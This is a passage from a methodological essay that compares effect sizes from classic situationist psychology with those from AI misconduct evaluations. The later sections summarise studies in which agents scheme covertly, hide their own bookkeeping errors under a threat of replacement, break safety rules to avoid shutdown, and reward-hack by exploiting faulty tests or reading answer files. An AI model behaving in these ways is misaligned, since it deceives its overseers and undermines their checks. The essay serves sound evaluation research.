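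Romero finds the argument from expectation Doris's most persuasive, but points out that nobody has said whether the expectations are those of ordinary people or of philosophers who believe in virtue, or how large a trait effect they expect. Without a number, we can't tell whether the shortfall is disconcerting or slight. Romero also notices a tension in the half of the argument about situations. If effects in social psychology are at most medium, as Doris accepts, they can hardly be disproportionately larger than an expectation of "small". Funder and Ozer wrote in 2019 that they knew of no study comparing people's beliefs about the influence of personality with its actual influence.

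The missing measurement would not be hard to make, at least for a single experiment. A researcher could describe the hurry experiment to people who have never heard of it and ask what percentage of students will help in each condition. Suppose they say 60 percent of those with time to spare and 50 percent of those who are late. For equal groups, that forecast converts to a correlation of −.10, while the actual correlation for those conditions was −.55 (in a sample of only 18). The difference would measure how much they underestimated the effect of hurry. Asking them to forecast the helping rates of students with high and low scores on a compassion scale would do the same for traits. *Hypothesizing effect size*, an article on study design, gives a general reason for writing down such forecasts beforehand, which is that researchers interpret results relative to expectations anyway.

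Both forecasts are necessary because we can't infer how someone misjudges traits from how they misjudge situations. Funder considers the assumption that the effects of persons and situations are zero-sum the deeper flaw in the idea of a fundamental attribution error. A forecaster could underestimate both, for instance by expecting everyone to behave much the same everywhere.

### Why Milgram's result is still astonishing

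Converting Milgram's effects to correlations of about .40 loses some information. The famous result is the percentage of people who obeyed in one condition, whereas r describes a difference between conditions.

Milgram's result is astonishing because the psychiatrists had forecast that only about one person in 800 would obey, according to Haslam and colleagues' figures. If Milgram had run a hundred other versions and found 62.5 percent obedience in every one, the correlation between version and obedience would have been zero, but the result would have been just as disturbing.

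The same correlation can also occur at different overall levels of obedience. If 77.5 percent of people had obeyed with the experimenter present and 37.5 percent with the experimenter away, the correlation would still have been .40, although many more people would have given the maximum shock. A correlation can also be almost perfect and surprise nobody. Drivers stop at red lights and go at green ones, so the color of the light predicts stopping much better than manipulations in social psychology usually predict behavior.

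The published .42 comes from comparing versions of Milgram's experiment that differed in how isolated the victim was. Every version had an experimenter giving orders, a generator whose shocks rose by small steps, and the prestige of a scientific study. These features may well be what made so many people obey, but because they were the same in every version, the .42 does not measure their effect. Changing one of them can make a much larger difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two experimenters gave contradictory orders, participants stopped almost at once. Comparing this version with the one in which 65 percent went to the end gives a correlation of about .69, assuming groups of equal size.

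We can also express the psychiatrists' forecasting error as a correlation. If we treat their estimate as a second group of the same size, the correlation between "forecast or actual" and obedience is about .67, well above the .40 for the experimenter's presence. This is roughly the comparison Romero asks for, in the one case where the expectation is on record. But it measures only how wrong the psychiatrists were and doesn't explain why. They may have underestimated the situation, or they may have underestimated how obedient people are by nature. The encyclopedia describes two replies to Doris along these lines. The first is that perhaps participants did care about the victim, but their respect for authority outweighed it. In the second, the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver suggest that people in such experiments are confused and afraid of embarrassment, and don't realize how strong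 that fear is.

Someone helps in public conflicts more often than a reader of the bystander experiments might expect. The encyclopedia cites a study of 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in three countries, in which at least one bystander intervened 91 percent of the time. On average, about 16 people were present and fewer than four stepped in.

### What the equal coefficients refute

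Because the coefficients are equal, it is inconsistent to call .40 negligible for traits and overwhelming for situations. Squaring two equal correlations, converting them to success rates or assigning them size labels gives the same result for both, as long as the base rates and the type of measurement are the same.

The similar size of situational effects and personality correlations doesn't refute Doris, who argues against the belief that most people have robust traits, such as compassion that they show reliably in very different circumstances. "You can't squeeze robust traits out of r≤.3," Doris writes in a passage that Romero quotes, and finding that hurry has a similar coefficient doesn't make compassion more reliable. Even with a correlation of .40, many people who score high on compassion could still walk past someone who needs help.

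However, trait correlations are weaker evidence for Doris's conclusion than they appear, for the same reason that .42 does not capture Milgram's result. In a town where everyone was equally compassionate and always stopped for a stranger in trouble, a questionnaire on compassion could not correlate with helping, because nobody would differ. So a low correlation counts against large and consistent differences between people, but it is compatible with everyone being kind. A low rate of helping is better evidence against widespread compassion, such as the 10 percent of seminary students who offered help when they were running late. Even a low rate does not rebut a common defense of virtue ethics, that virtue is rare, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes was the view of Plato and Aristotle.

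The two kinds of effect also differ in their practical use. A school that wants more helpful students can give all of them more time between classes, whereas it can use a correlation with agreeableness mostly to decide whom to admit. Primbs and colleagues recommend judging an effect against what it costs to produce, and by that standard an inexpensive change of circumstances could be worth more than a trait with the same r. This advantage depends on the effect occurring outside the laboratory, and for several of the classic manipulations the evidence for an effect as large as .40 is weak.

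## Putting scenario factors and model differences on one scale

Evaluators who test AI models for unwanted behavior can change a scenario factor (a single feature of the test scenario, such as whether the model has a long-term goal), or they can run a different model through the same scenario. The arithmetic used for the classic experiments converts the effect of either change to a correlation. It is less clear which result from research on people is the right comparison for a difference between models.

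### How models differ from experimental subjects

Psychologists usually recruit many people and treat them as a sample from a population, whereas AI evaluators deliberately pick a few models. In *Machine individuality*, for example, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) chose ten downloadable models to cover a range of developers, designs and sizes. Such a list isn't a sample from any clear population, so a figure for how much models differ describes only the models on the list. Adding three slightly different versions of one model would change the figure.

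A model can also answer the same question many times independently, which people can't do because they can't completely forget their earlier thoughts (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Darley and Latané could observe each student's response to the seizure only once, but an evaluator can run one model through the same emergency 1,000 times and measure how often it helps.

The most important difference between model identity and a trait score is that model identity covers everything about the model, including its training, its size and any instructions its developer builds in, while a trait score is one measurement of a person. Knowing which model produced a run is like knowing which student took part in an experiment. A model's average rate across scenarios is like a person's average across situations, so the effect of model identity corresponds to the whole person component.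 Comparing it with Mischel's personality coefficient would overstate how much model differences matter.

The AI counterpart of a trait correlation needs a separate measurement, such as each model's score on an honesty questionnaire, to predict how often the model lies in the test scenarios. If all models have the same number of runs, then

correlation of score with single runs = correlation of score with models' rates × eta for models.

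Suppose the score correlates .60 with the models' rates of lying, and the eta for model identity is .34. The score's correlation with lying in single runs is then .60 × .34, or .20, which we can fairly compare with a personality coefficient. This correlation can never exceed eta. It is very imprecise, because the sample size for the .60 is the number of models. With ten models, the 95 percent interval for the .60 runs from −.05 to .89.

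Questionnaires may also be poor measures of a model's traits. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) note in *From Representations to Behaviors* that telling a model to play a persona can change how it describes itself while its behavior in concrete situations matches the description only weakly. They instead looked inside one model for patterns of activity associated with traits such as agreeableness. Strengthening or weakening these patterns shifted the model's choices in both directions. Researchers can therefore manipulate a trait in a model and calculate a phi for that manipulation, whereas they cannot adjust a person's agreeableness and repeat the experiment.

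### Matched comparisons

Imagine that an AI agent doing a company's bookkeeping discovers that it has made an error, and evaluators record whether it hides the error. In half of the runs, its instructions warn that agents that make errors will be replaced. Four models each complete 50 runs with the warning and 50 without it:

| Model | No warning | Warning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 4% |
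| B | 8% | 16% | 12% |
| C | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| D | 26% | 54% | 40% |
| Average | 12% | 28% | 20% |

The base rate, p, is 20 percent. For a factor with two levels and equal numbers of runs,

phi = ½ × difference in rates / √(p(1 − p)) = .08 / .40 = .20.

The half is the standard deviation of a factor coded 0 and 1, and the square root is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no outcome. For the models,

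eta = standard deviation of the models' rates / √(p(1 − p)) = .136 / .40 = .34.

This is the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of models rather than by one less. With two models, it equals half the difference between their rates, so the two formulas agree and the base rate puts the same ceiling on phi for both effects.

However, .34 and .20 are not quite comparable, because four groups usually spread out more than two. One solution is to compare the two-level factor with pairs of models, using phi for both. The six pairs have a typical (root mean square) half-difference of 11 percentage points, which gives a phi of about .28 at this base rate. The other solution is to compare all versions of the scenario with all models, using eta for both. For example, three two-level factors produce eight versions, which an evaluator can treat as one variable with eight groups,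 as we did with the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment.

Matching the number of groups doesn't remove the influence of which models we compare:

| Models compared | Base rate | Effect of the warning | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 20% | .20 | .34 |
| A and D | 22% | .19 | .43 |
| C and D | 32% | .28 | .17 |

The model matters more than twice as much as the warning when comparing A and D, but less than the warning when comparing C and D. A company choosing between C and D should use the last row. But an evaluator who picks a pair after seeing the results could make scenarios look more powerful than models by choosing C and D, or less powerful by choosing A and D. The evaluator can also enlarge the scenario effect by making the warning more threatening.

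### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every model is tested on every version of every scenario. In the bookkeeping example, the evaluators might write 20 stories about an agent that finds its own error, each with and without the warning, and run all four models through all 40 versions. If model A had only accounting stories and model D only medical ones, any difference between the stories would look like a difference between the models. Differences in the software through which the models act could be mistaken for model differences in the same way. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) avoids this problem by crossing three models with two such programs.

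If the design is balanced, the rates and the two formulas are enough to estimate the main effects. A mixed-effects logistic model also estimates the interactions and can cope with missing or unequal numbers of runs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + model + factor + scenario + (model × factor) + (model × scenario) + (factor × scenario).

Here p is the probability that a single run shows the behavior, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. Each run is like tossing a weighted coin that lands heads with probability p, so the equation needs no separate term for run-to-run noise. The model × factor term allows the warning to affect some models more than others, and the model × scenario term allows a model to behave unusually badly in one story.

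A mixed-effects model combines fixed effects, which describe particular levels, with random effects, which treat the levels as draws from a population and estimate its spread. Evaluators usually treat scenarios as random because they want to generalize to similar scenarios they did not write. Studies differ in how they treat models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats models as fixed and questions as random, which suits a short, hand-picked list of models. Kriegmair and Wulff treat their ten models as random.

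*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, for fitting such models to AI evaluations. The estimate for each group also uses data from the other groups. For example, an AI model that hid no errors in 20 runs has an observed rate of zero, so its observed log odds are minus infinity. Including data from the other AI models gives a low but usable estimate instead.

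The size of the interaction depends on whether we measure it in percentage points or odds. In the table above, the warning raises the rate of hiding errors by 4 percentage points in model A and 28 in model D, but it roughly triples the odds in both. Percentage points are more useful to someone worried about damage to the company, because they reflect how many more errors are hidden.

For the same reason, variance shares on the log-odds scale are not squares of phi or eta. On that scale, run-to-run noise has a fixed variance of about 3.29. If the models' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, model identity accounts for 1/4.29, or 23 percent, of the variance. But if the behavior occurs in fewer than 2 percent of runs, the same models may account for only about 2.5 percent of the variance in whether it occurs. To get comparable effect sizes, we should use the fitted statistical model to predict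 each rate, average the predictions over scenarios, and put the averages into the two formulas.

*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits a statistical model with main effects only and warns that the residual therefore includes interactions as well as noise. Such interactions can be large. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models in many languages. Model identity accounted for 66.7 percent of the variance on tests of understanding, but on reasoning tests the largest component, at 46.3 percent, was the interaction between model and test. These percentages describe scores averaged over many questions, so they are not comparable with shares of single-run variance.

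### Run-to-run noise

Chance alone makes identical models look different. If ten models all have a true rate of 20 percent and each completes 25 runs, their observed rates will typically give an eta of about .19. With k models and N independent runs in total, the expected eta squared from chance is c = (k − 1)/(N − 1), and the corrected value is

corrected eta² = (eta² − c) / (1 − c).

For the four bookkeeping models, with 400 runs in total, the correction lowers eta only from .34 to .33. If the runs come from several scenarios, they are not independent, and the correction should come from the mixed-effects model.

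Researchers can rarely make this correction for people, because nobody meets exactly the same situation twice. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, cite a study of Reddit users in which 72 to 74 percent of the variance in trait-related behavior was within persons, but this included measurement noise. With models, researchers can repeat the same input to separate real variation from noise. Kriegmair and Wulff had each model rate more than 100,000 words five times on qualities such as how moral or exciting they were. On average, the interaction between model and word accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance. They then simulated data with no interaction and refitted their statistical model 100 times, and noise never produced an apparent interaction as large as 0.1 percent of the variance.

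Some of the noise comes from the grader. When an AI model judges the outcomes, it may judge the same response differently on a second run. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that rerunning the same grading on the same prompts and responses moved the overall score by only about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2 percent of prompts. It therefore recommends comparing every change of setup with an unchanged repeat.

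A model's temperature controls the randomness of its output, but setting it to zero doesn't remove all the noise from its scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that scores from single runs still varied by several percentage points. Setting it to zero can also distort effect sizes. Suppose one model answers "yes" to a one-word question 40 percent of the time and another 60 percent, for a phi of .20. If temperature zero made each model always give its more likely answer, phi would be 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using temperature zero unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature.

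### Why more runs don't replace more scenarios

Repeating one scenario shows how a model behaves in that scenario. It cannot show whether the scenario is typical. Miller works through a case in which the probability of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the question. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs of the same question is 1/6. For s scenarios with n runs each, the variance of the average is 1/(12s) + 1/(6sn). The same 100 runs can therefore give very different precision:

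| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 29 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

Even infinitely many runs of the ten scenarios would leave a standard error of 9 points.

Wang found that when two models are compared on the same questions, run-to-run noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated runs helps considerably. On one benchmark of 500 math problems, the run-to-run noise was about twice as large. But those benchmarks contain hundreds of questions, and the same ones tend to be hard for both models. A test with five handwritten stories about deception cannot rely on either advantage.

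A scenario's wording can matter more than the factor under study. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) analyzes an AI system's decisions on 1,000 complaints that two AI models rewrote in the styles of 36 personas. Persona effects that held for both rewriters accounted for 1.6 percent of the variance between versions of the same complaint, while differences between the rewriters accounted for 47 percent. No number of repeated runs with a single rewriter could have revealed those differences.

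NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator who cares about only one scenario can repeat it. Otherwise, it is better to use most of the runs on new scenarios and keep enough repeats to measure the noise. Separating noise from the highest-order interaction takes at least two runs per combination of factors. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) generally used at least 30 runs per question to measure how consistent a model's errors were.

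### An example with classroom ratings

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used a crossed analysis to compare the effects of model choice and prompt choice. They had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of elementary school math lessons, using a basic prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with extra details of the rating scale. For each rating, they standardized the model's score and an estimate of how much the teacher improved students' learning, then squared the difference. They divided the variance in these squared errors among models, prompts, rating items, transcripts and their interactions. The last column below shows the square root of each share, which is comparable with eta.

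| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | .07 | .02 to .18 | .26 |
| Prompt | .02 | 0 to .58 | .14 |
| Model × prompt | .02 | 0 to .04 | .14 |
| Model × item × transcript | .19 | .05 to .23 | .44 |
| Four-way interaction and noise | .24 | .06 to .29 | .49 |

Hardy and Kim conclude that model choice and prompt choice both have little effect. The interval for prompts does not support this, because it runs from no effect to more than half of the variance. Hardy and Kim take its long upper tail as a sign that prompts occasionally cause large errors. A simpler explanation is that three prompts are too few to estimate how much prompts vary. The interval for the four rating items is similarly wide (.01 to .62), while the interval for the 16 models is much narrower.

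The answer also depends on which factors the interactions are attributed to. The model, the prompt and their two-way interaction account for about 11 percent of the variance. Adding every other component that involves the model or the prompt, including the last row, raises the total to about 77 percent. Hardy and Kim call this kind of sum an optimistic ceiling on what changing the model or prompt could affect, because a model that does better on one transcript may do worse on the next.

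A test of misconduct could use the same design with two changes. Hardy and Kim analyzed a graded error, so a yes-or-no outcome would need the logistic version. The test would also need more than one run per combination to separate noise from the four-way interaction, since the last row mixes the two.

### Small differences over many runs

Model identity may explain little of what happens in a single run and still be easy to detect. Suppose it accounts for 2.25 percent of single-run variance, an eta of .15. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages over 400 independent runs per model have a reliability of

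400 × .0225 / (1 + 399 × .0225) = .90,

so a second set of 400 runs would rank the models in nearly the same order. At a base rate of 20 percent, an eta of .15 means that the models' rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. A model at 26 percent and another at 14 percent would be hard to tell apart from a few runs, but over 10,000 runs they would differ by about 1,200 incidents.

The 400 runs are independent only if they don't share scenarios, or if models don't react differently to particular scenarios. If the interaction between model and scenario accounts for another 5 percent of the variance, and run-to-run noise for the rest, then

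reliability = .0225 / (.0225 + .05/s + .9275/(sn)),

where s is again the number of scenarios and n the runs of each.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Reliability of the models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | .90 |
| 40 | 10 | .86 |
| 10 | 40 | .75 |
| 1 | 400 | .30 |

A ranking of models from a single scenario mostly reflects how they react to that one story. Rerunning the story would give almost the same ranking, which could mislead the evaluator into trusting it.

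As with people, it would be unfair to compare a reliability of .90 for averages with a single-run phi for the warning.

### What to report

A report on an AI experiment of this kind should include:

- The rate of the behavior for each model in each condition, with the numbers of scenarios and runs.
- Effect sizes for both the scenario factor and the models, calculated from single runs and matched for the number of groups, with intervals. To calculate the intervals, evaluators can repeatedly resample whole scenarios, keeping all runs of a scenario together. Miller found that ignoring such grouping made the standard error on one reading test about a third of its proper size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formulas also understate uncertainty when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points.
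- The interaction between model and factor, preferably as the factor's effect on each model in percentage points. An average effect of 16 points could mean 16 in every model, or 64 in one and none in the other three.
- The temperature, any instructions and software that differed between models, and how often the grader changed its verdict on an unchanged repeat.
- How the evaluators chose the models and scenarios, and what they discarded. If they rewrote a story until one model misbehaved, the effect sizes describe a story selected for producing a difference.

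## What AI experiments show when their results are converted

Several AI studies from 2026 report misconduct rates that we can convert into correlations. The effects of changing a scenario feature range from nearly zero to .77, and the effects of swapping one model for another range from zero to .67. Neither kind of effect is consistently larger. Their relative size depends on which feature the evaluators changed, which scenarios they kept and which models they tested.

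The studies report percentages and odds ratios, which we converted to the phi and eta values below using the formulas from the bookkeeping example. Most of the published rates are rounded, and we assume equal numbers of runs in each group unless otherwise stated.

### A long-term goal and a threat

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the assigned task. Each of the 400 scenarios gives the agent a role, files, tools, and a harmless task that it can complete honestly. In one scenario, the agent audits a bank's computer security. The evaluators could give the agent a long-term goal, such as making the bank dependent on it so that the bank keeps using it. They could also add pressure, such as a warning that the bank will end the agent's contract if it finds no serious problems.

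With neither addition, the agents schemed in 21.7 to 31.9 percent of runs, depending on the model. With the long-term goal, the rates were 81.2 percent for Qwen3-8B, 79.1 for Qwen3-32B, 75.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74.4 for o1, an average of 77.6. If we take the middle of the first range, 26.8 percent, as the average without a goal, then

phi = ½ × (.776 − .268) / √(.522 × .478) = .254 / .4995 = .51.

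The true average could be anywhere in that range, but even at its ends, phi would be .46 or .56.

| Comparison | Rates | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term goal absent or present | 27% and 78% | .51 |
| Pressure absent or present, no goal | 2.0 to 8.5 points higher with pressure | .02 to .10 |
| The two most different models, no goal | 21.7% and 31.9% | .12 |
| The two most different models, with the goal | 74.4% and 81.2% | .08 |

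The effect of the goal was larger than any of the five classic coefficients (.36 to .42) and more than four times the largest difference between models, but pressure had no more effect than a change of model. An evaluator who varied only the goal would therefore conclude that scenarios matter far more than models. Varying only the pressure would lead them to conclude that neither matters much.

Picking the two most different models after seeing the results inflates the effect of model choice, but that effect is still small. With the goal present, the eta for all four models is .06, and chance alone would typically produce about .04 with roughly 400 runs per model. But these four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two are different sizes of the same model, so the results provide little evidence about how much current models differ.

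The effect of the goal is large partly because of how Ruan and colleagues defined scheming. Their instructions for writing scenarios required the long-term goal to conflict with the task. An AI judge labeled a run as scheming if it showed both a misaligned goal and some sign of covertness, and either could appear in the agent's written reasoning alone. An agent that adopts the goal in its instructions therefore meets the first condition. The goal's effect is more like that of the experimenter's orders in Milgram's series (.64) than that of moving the experiment to a shabby office (.15). The result is still informative, because an agent could have refused the goal or pursued it openly.

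The judge also made mistakes. When people checked a sample of runs, its accuracy and its precision (the share of its scheming labels that were correct) were both 83.03 percent, and it missed no scheming. This is possible only if the judge had labeled every run in the sample as scheming. The check could therefore measure how often those labels were wrong, but not how reliably the judge recognizes runs without scheming. If 17 percent of its scheming labels were wrong both with and without the goal, the corrected phi would be about .43.

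### Scenarios selected for misconduct

Ruan and colleagues first ran four models through the scenarios they had generated, giving the agent a long-term goal and a light hint that encouraged it to pursue that goal. They kept a scenario only if the judge found scheming in at least one model's run. This is a sensible way to collect scenarios in which scheming is possible, but they warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often agents scheme in real use.

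However, they selected scenarios with the goal present and later measured the effect of adding the goal. This could exaggerate the effect, as would testing a headache pill mainly on people who had already felt better after taking it. For example, suppose that they discarded as many scenarios as they kept, and that agents would have schemed in 10 percent of runs of the discarded ones, with or without the goal. Across all the scenarios, the effect of the goal would then be .27 instead of .51, and the largest difference between models without the goal would be .07 instead of .12.

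In this invented case, selection nearly doubles both effects but hardly changes their ratio. Other selection rules could change the ratio. For example, if evaluators kept only scenarios in which every model misbehaved, they would discard the scenarios that show differences between models.

The screening does not seem to have favored scenarios that suited the models used in it. The average scheming rate with the goal was 77.4 percent for Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were used in the screening, and 77.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and o1, which were not.

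Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, designed their scenarios so that an agent could be more useful, or avoid being shut down, by breaking a safety rule. An automated critic scored each draft, and another step rewrote it until this conflict was sharp enough. Most of the ten models they tested broke the rules in more than 65 percent of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in more than 98 percent.

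Those rates are hard to interpret by themselves. Half of the actions available to the agent were harmful, so an agent that chose at random would have ended about half of its runs with a violation. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest rate, also wrote the scenarios and simulated the environment. This may partly explain its high rate, but we can't determine that from the published rate alone.

Very tempting scenarios can also hide differences between models. Wang and colleagues report that the misconduct rate reached 98.7 percent when the agent received no feedback from its environment. If two models averaged that rate, the largest possible phi between them would be √(.013 / .987) = .11, so almost any two models would look alike. Similarly, extraversion predicts people's behavior less well when they are under strong pressure to act a certain way.

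### Which models are on the list

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by an AI security company, covers many more models. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and has results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

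Gray Swan and Faisal together report individual rates for 12 of the 20 models. The last column below shows phi when two models are compared and eta when more than two are.

| Models compared | Cheating rates | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8%, 4.1%, 8.0% | .15 |
| The same three, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8%, 4.1%, 8.0%, 50.9%, 62.8% | .60 |
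| All 12 models with individual rates | 0.8% to 62.8% | .50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8%, 62.8% | .67 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.0%, 62.8% | .57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 4.1%, 14.1% | .17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1%, 4.1% | 0 |

For the five models in the second row, the average rate is 25.3 percent and the standard deviation is 26.1 points, so

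eta = .261 / √(.253 × .747) = .261 / .435 = .60.

Adding two models to the first row quadruples the effect, so an evaluator could support either conclusion by choosing which models to report, as in the bookkeeping example. The 12-model figure better describes the models on the market, but it is not neutral either, because the 12 include the best and worst of the 20.

The table also shows that letting one model represent its developer is risky. Two Google models differ by .57, nearly as much as the best and worst models in the test. An evaluator who compared one model from each company could get very different results depending on which Google model they picked.

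A company choosing among the three models in the first row should not conclude from the .15 that the choice is unimportant, because Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. The phi for that pair is only .18, but the highest possible phi at such a low base rate is .21. The rates are uncertain, however. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and that the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If each model had about 125 runs, correcting for chance would lower the value in the first row from .15 to about .13.

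Gray Swan's .60 for the effect of the model and SchemeArena's .51 for the effect of a long-term goal are too different in origin to show that models matter slightly more than scenarios. They come from different tests of different models, and one compares five groups while the other compares two. Gray Swan's own data can't settle the question either, because its published averages don't isolate the effect of changing one feature of a scenario.

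### Cheating neighbors and assigned exposure

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides both kinds of effect for the same task. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. Agents could also cheat by writing code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

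In the best-known result, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. With equal groups, this converts to

phi = ½ × (.44 − .02) / √(.23 × .77) = .21 / .42 = .50.

The agents in this experiment worked in networks of 256. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, and Vaid planted one cheater in each network.

Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbors. Except for the six agents next to the planted cheater, whether an agent had a cheating neighbor depended on what other agents had already done. Agents in a network where cheating was spreading were more likely to have cheating neighbors, and they may also have had more reason to cheat, for instance because their problem made it easier. Cheating did depend on the problem. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, while on another,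 all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The .50 therefore mixes the influence of neighbors with differences between problems.

An earlier experiment with small teams had the same weakness and an even more striking result. Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. If the two groups were the same size, phi would be .90. But the cheats came from the agents' actual teammates, so teams working on problems that encouraged cheating would have had more cheats in their records.

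Other experiments by Vaid avoid this problem by controlling what each agent saw. In one, the record contained zero to three accepted cheats, with 78 agents for each combination of number and model. Random assignment matters less here than with people because the agents are copies of the same model and cannot differ before the experiment, so using the same problems in every condition is enough.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Average | Phi for the cheat |
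|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 70% | .57 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 48% | .77 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 38% | .42 |
| Average | 23% | 80% | 52% | .57 |

The team experiment's .90 can be compared with the .57 in the first row because all its agents were gpt-5.6-luna. The effect was more than a third smaller when the experiment controlled what the agents saw, but it was still larger than any of the classic coefficients. Confounding may not explain the whole gap, because the two experiments also differed in what the record contained when there was no cheat.

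Most of the effect came from the first cheat. The second and third together added only 4, 8 and 10 points for the three models. If we numbered the conditions 0 to 3 and calculated r, a straight line would fit these results much worse than it fitted those of the bystander experiment.

Each model was tested in both conditions, so we can compare the two effects directly. The differences between the models' average rates give an eta of .27, and the typical phi for a pair of models is .24. On this evidence, seeing one accepted cheat matters more than twice as much as the choice among these models.

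All three models come from OpenAI. In a separate experiment with the same kind of task, Vaid also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated, either alone or after seeing an accepted cheat. Adding it to the table with a rate of zero in both columns changes the comparison considerably:

| Models included | Effect of seeing a cheat | Typical effect of changing the model |
|---|---|---|
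| Three OpenAI models | .57 | .24 |
| The same three and Claude Opus 5.5 | .44 | .42 |

A model that never cheats lowers the average effect of exposure and increases the differences between models. Adding one such model changes the scenario's effect from clearly larger than the differences between models to nearly equal to them. Combining two experiments is not ideal, and working alone is not quite the same as seeing a record without cheats, but a model that never cheats in either condition would have this effect however we arranged the figures.

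The three OpenAI models also responded differently to the cheat. gpt-4.1 cheated the least when no accepted cheat was in view, but much more often than gpt-5.6-terra when one was. If the agents are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for phi is .70 to .83 for gpt-4.1 and .28 to .54 for gpt-5.6-terra, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect also differs when measured in odds instead of percentage points, since the odds of cheating rose about sixtyfold in gpt-4.1 and sevenfold in gpt-5.6-terra. A developer who tested each agent only on its own would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for use in a team.

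Small changes to the record also mattered. When Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96 to 68 percent, a phi of .36. In another experiment, an honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84, a phi of .43. But when the cheater posted a message endorsing the cheat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, so the message had practically no effect. All three changes were only a sentence or two of text, so how small a change looks is a poor guide to its effect on an agent.

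### Effects that differ in direction

The same change sometimes lowers misconduct in one model and raises it in another. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models through 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs. The models had to break into a simulated system to find a hidden piece of text. They could cheat by searching the internet for a published solution or by reading the answer from the files that ran the test. The first set of instructions didn't mention cheating, the second told the models to solve the task legitimately, and the third listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

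Cheating fell from 33.0 percent with no instruction to 8.5 percent with the strictest one, a phi of .30. Yet in four models, the anti-cheating instructions raised the rate. An average effect can't describe both groups of models, and in an extreme case, it would describe neither:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% | −.20 |
| Second | 20% | 40% | .22 |
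| Both combined | 40% | 40% | 0 |

In this invented example, an evaluator who pooled the runs would report that the instruction has no effect. One who tested only the first model would recommend it, and one who tested only the second would warn against it. The models differ by 40 points without the instruction and by zero with it, so there is no single model effect to compare with the scenario effect.

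However, some apparent reversals will be noise. Kouremetis had only 23 runs for each model under each instruction. A model whose true cheating rate was 5 percent with or without the strictest instruction would appear to cheat more with it about 36 percent of the time. Four reversals among 22 models are therefore weak evidence that such warnings can backfire. Repeating the runs for those four models would be an easy way to test this.

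The .30 also depends on how common cheating was to begin with. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scores the work. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit reduced the rate of such cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent of its original level. Those two figures imply a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent, so

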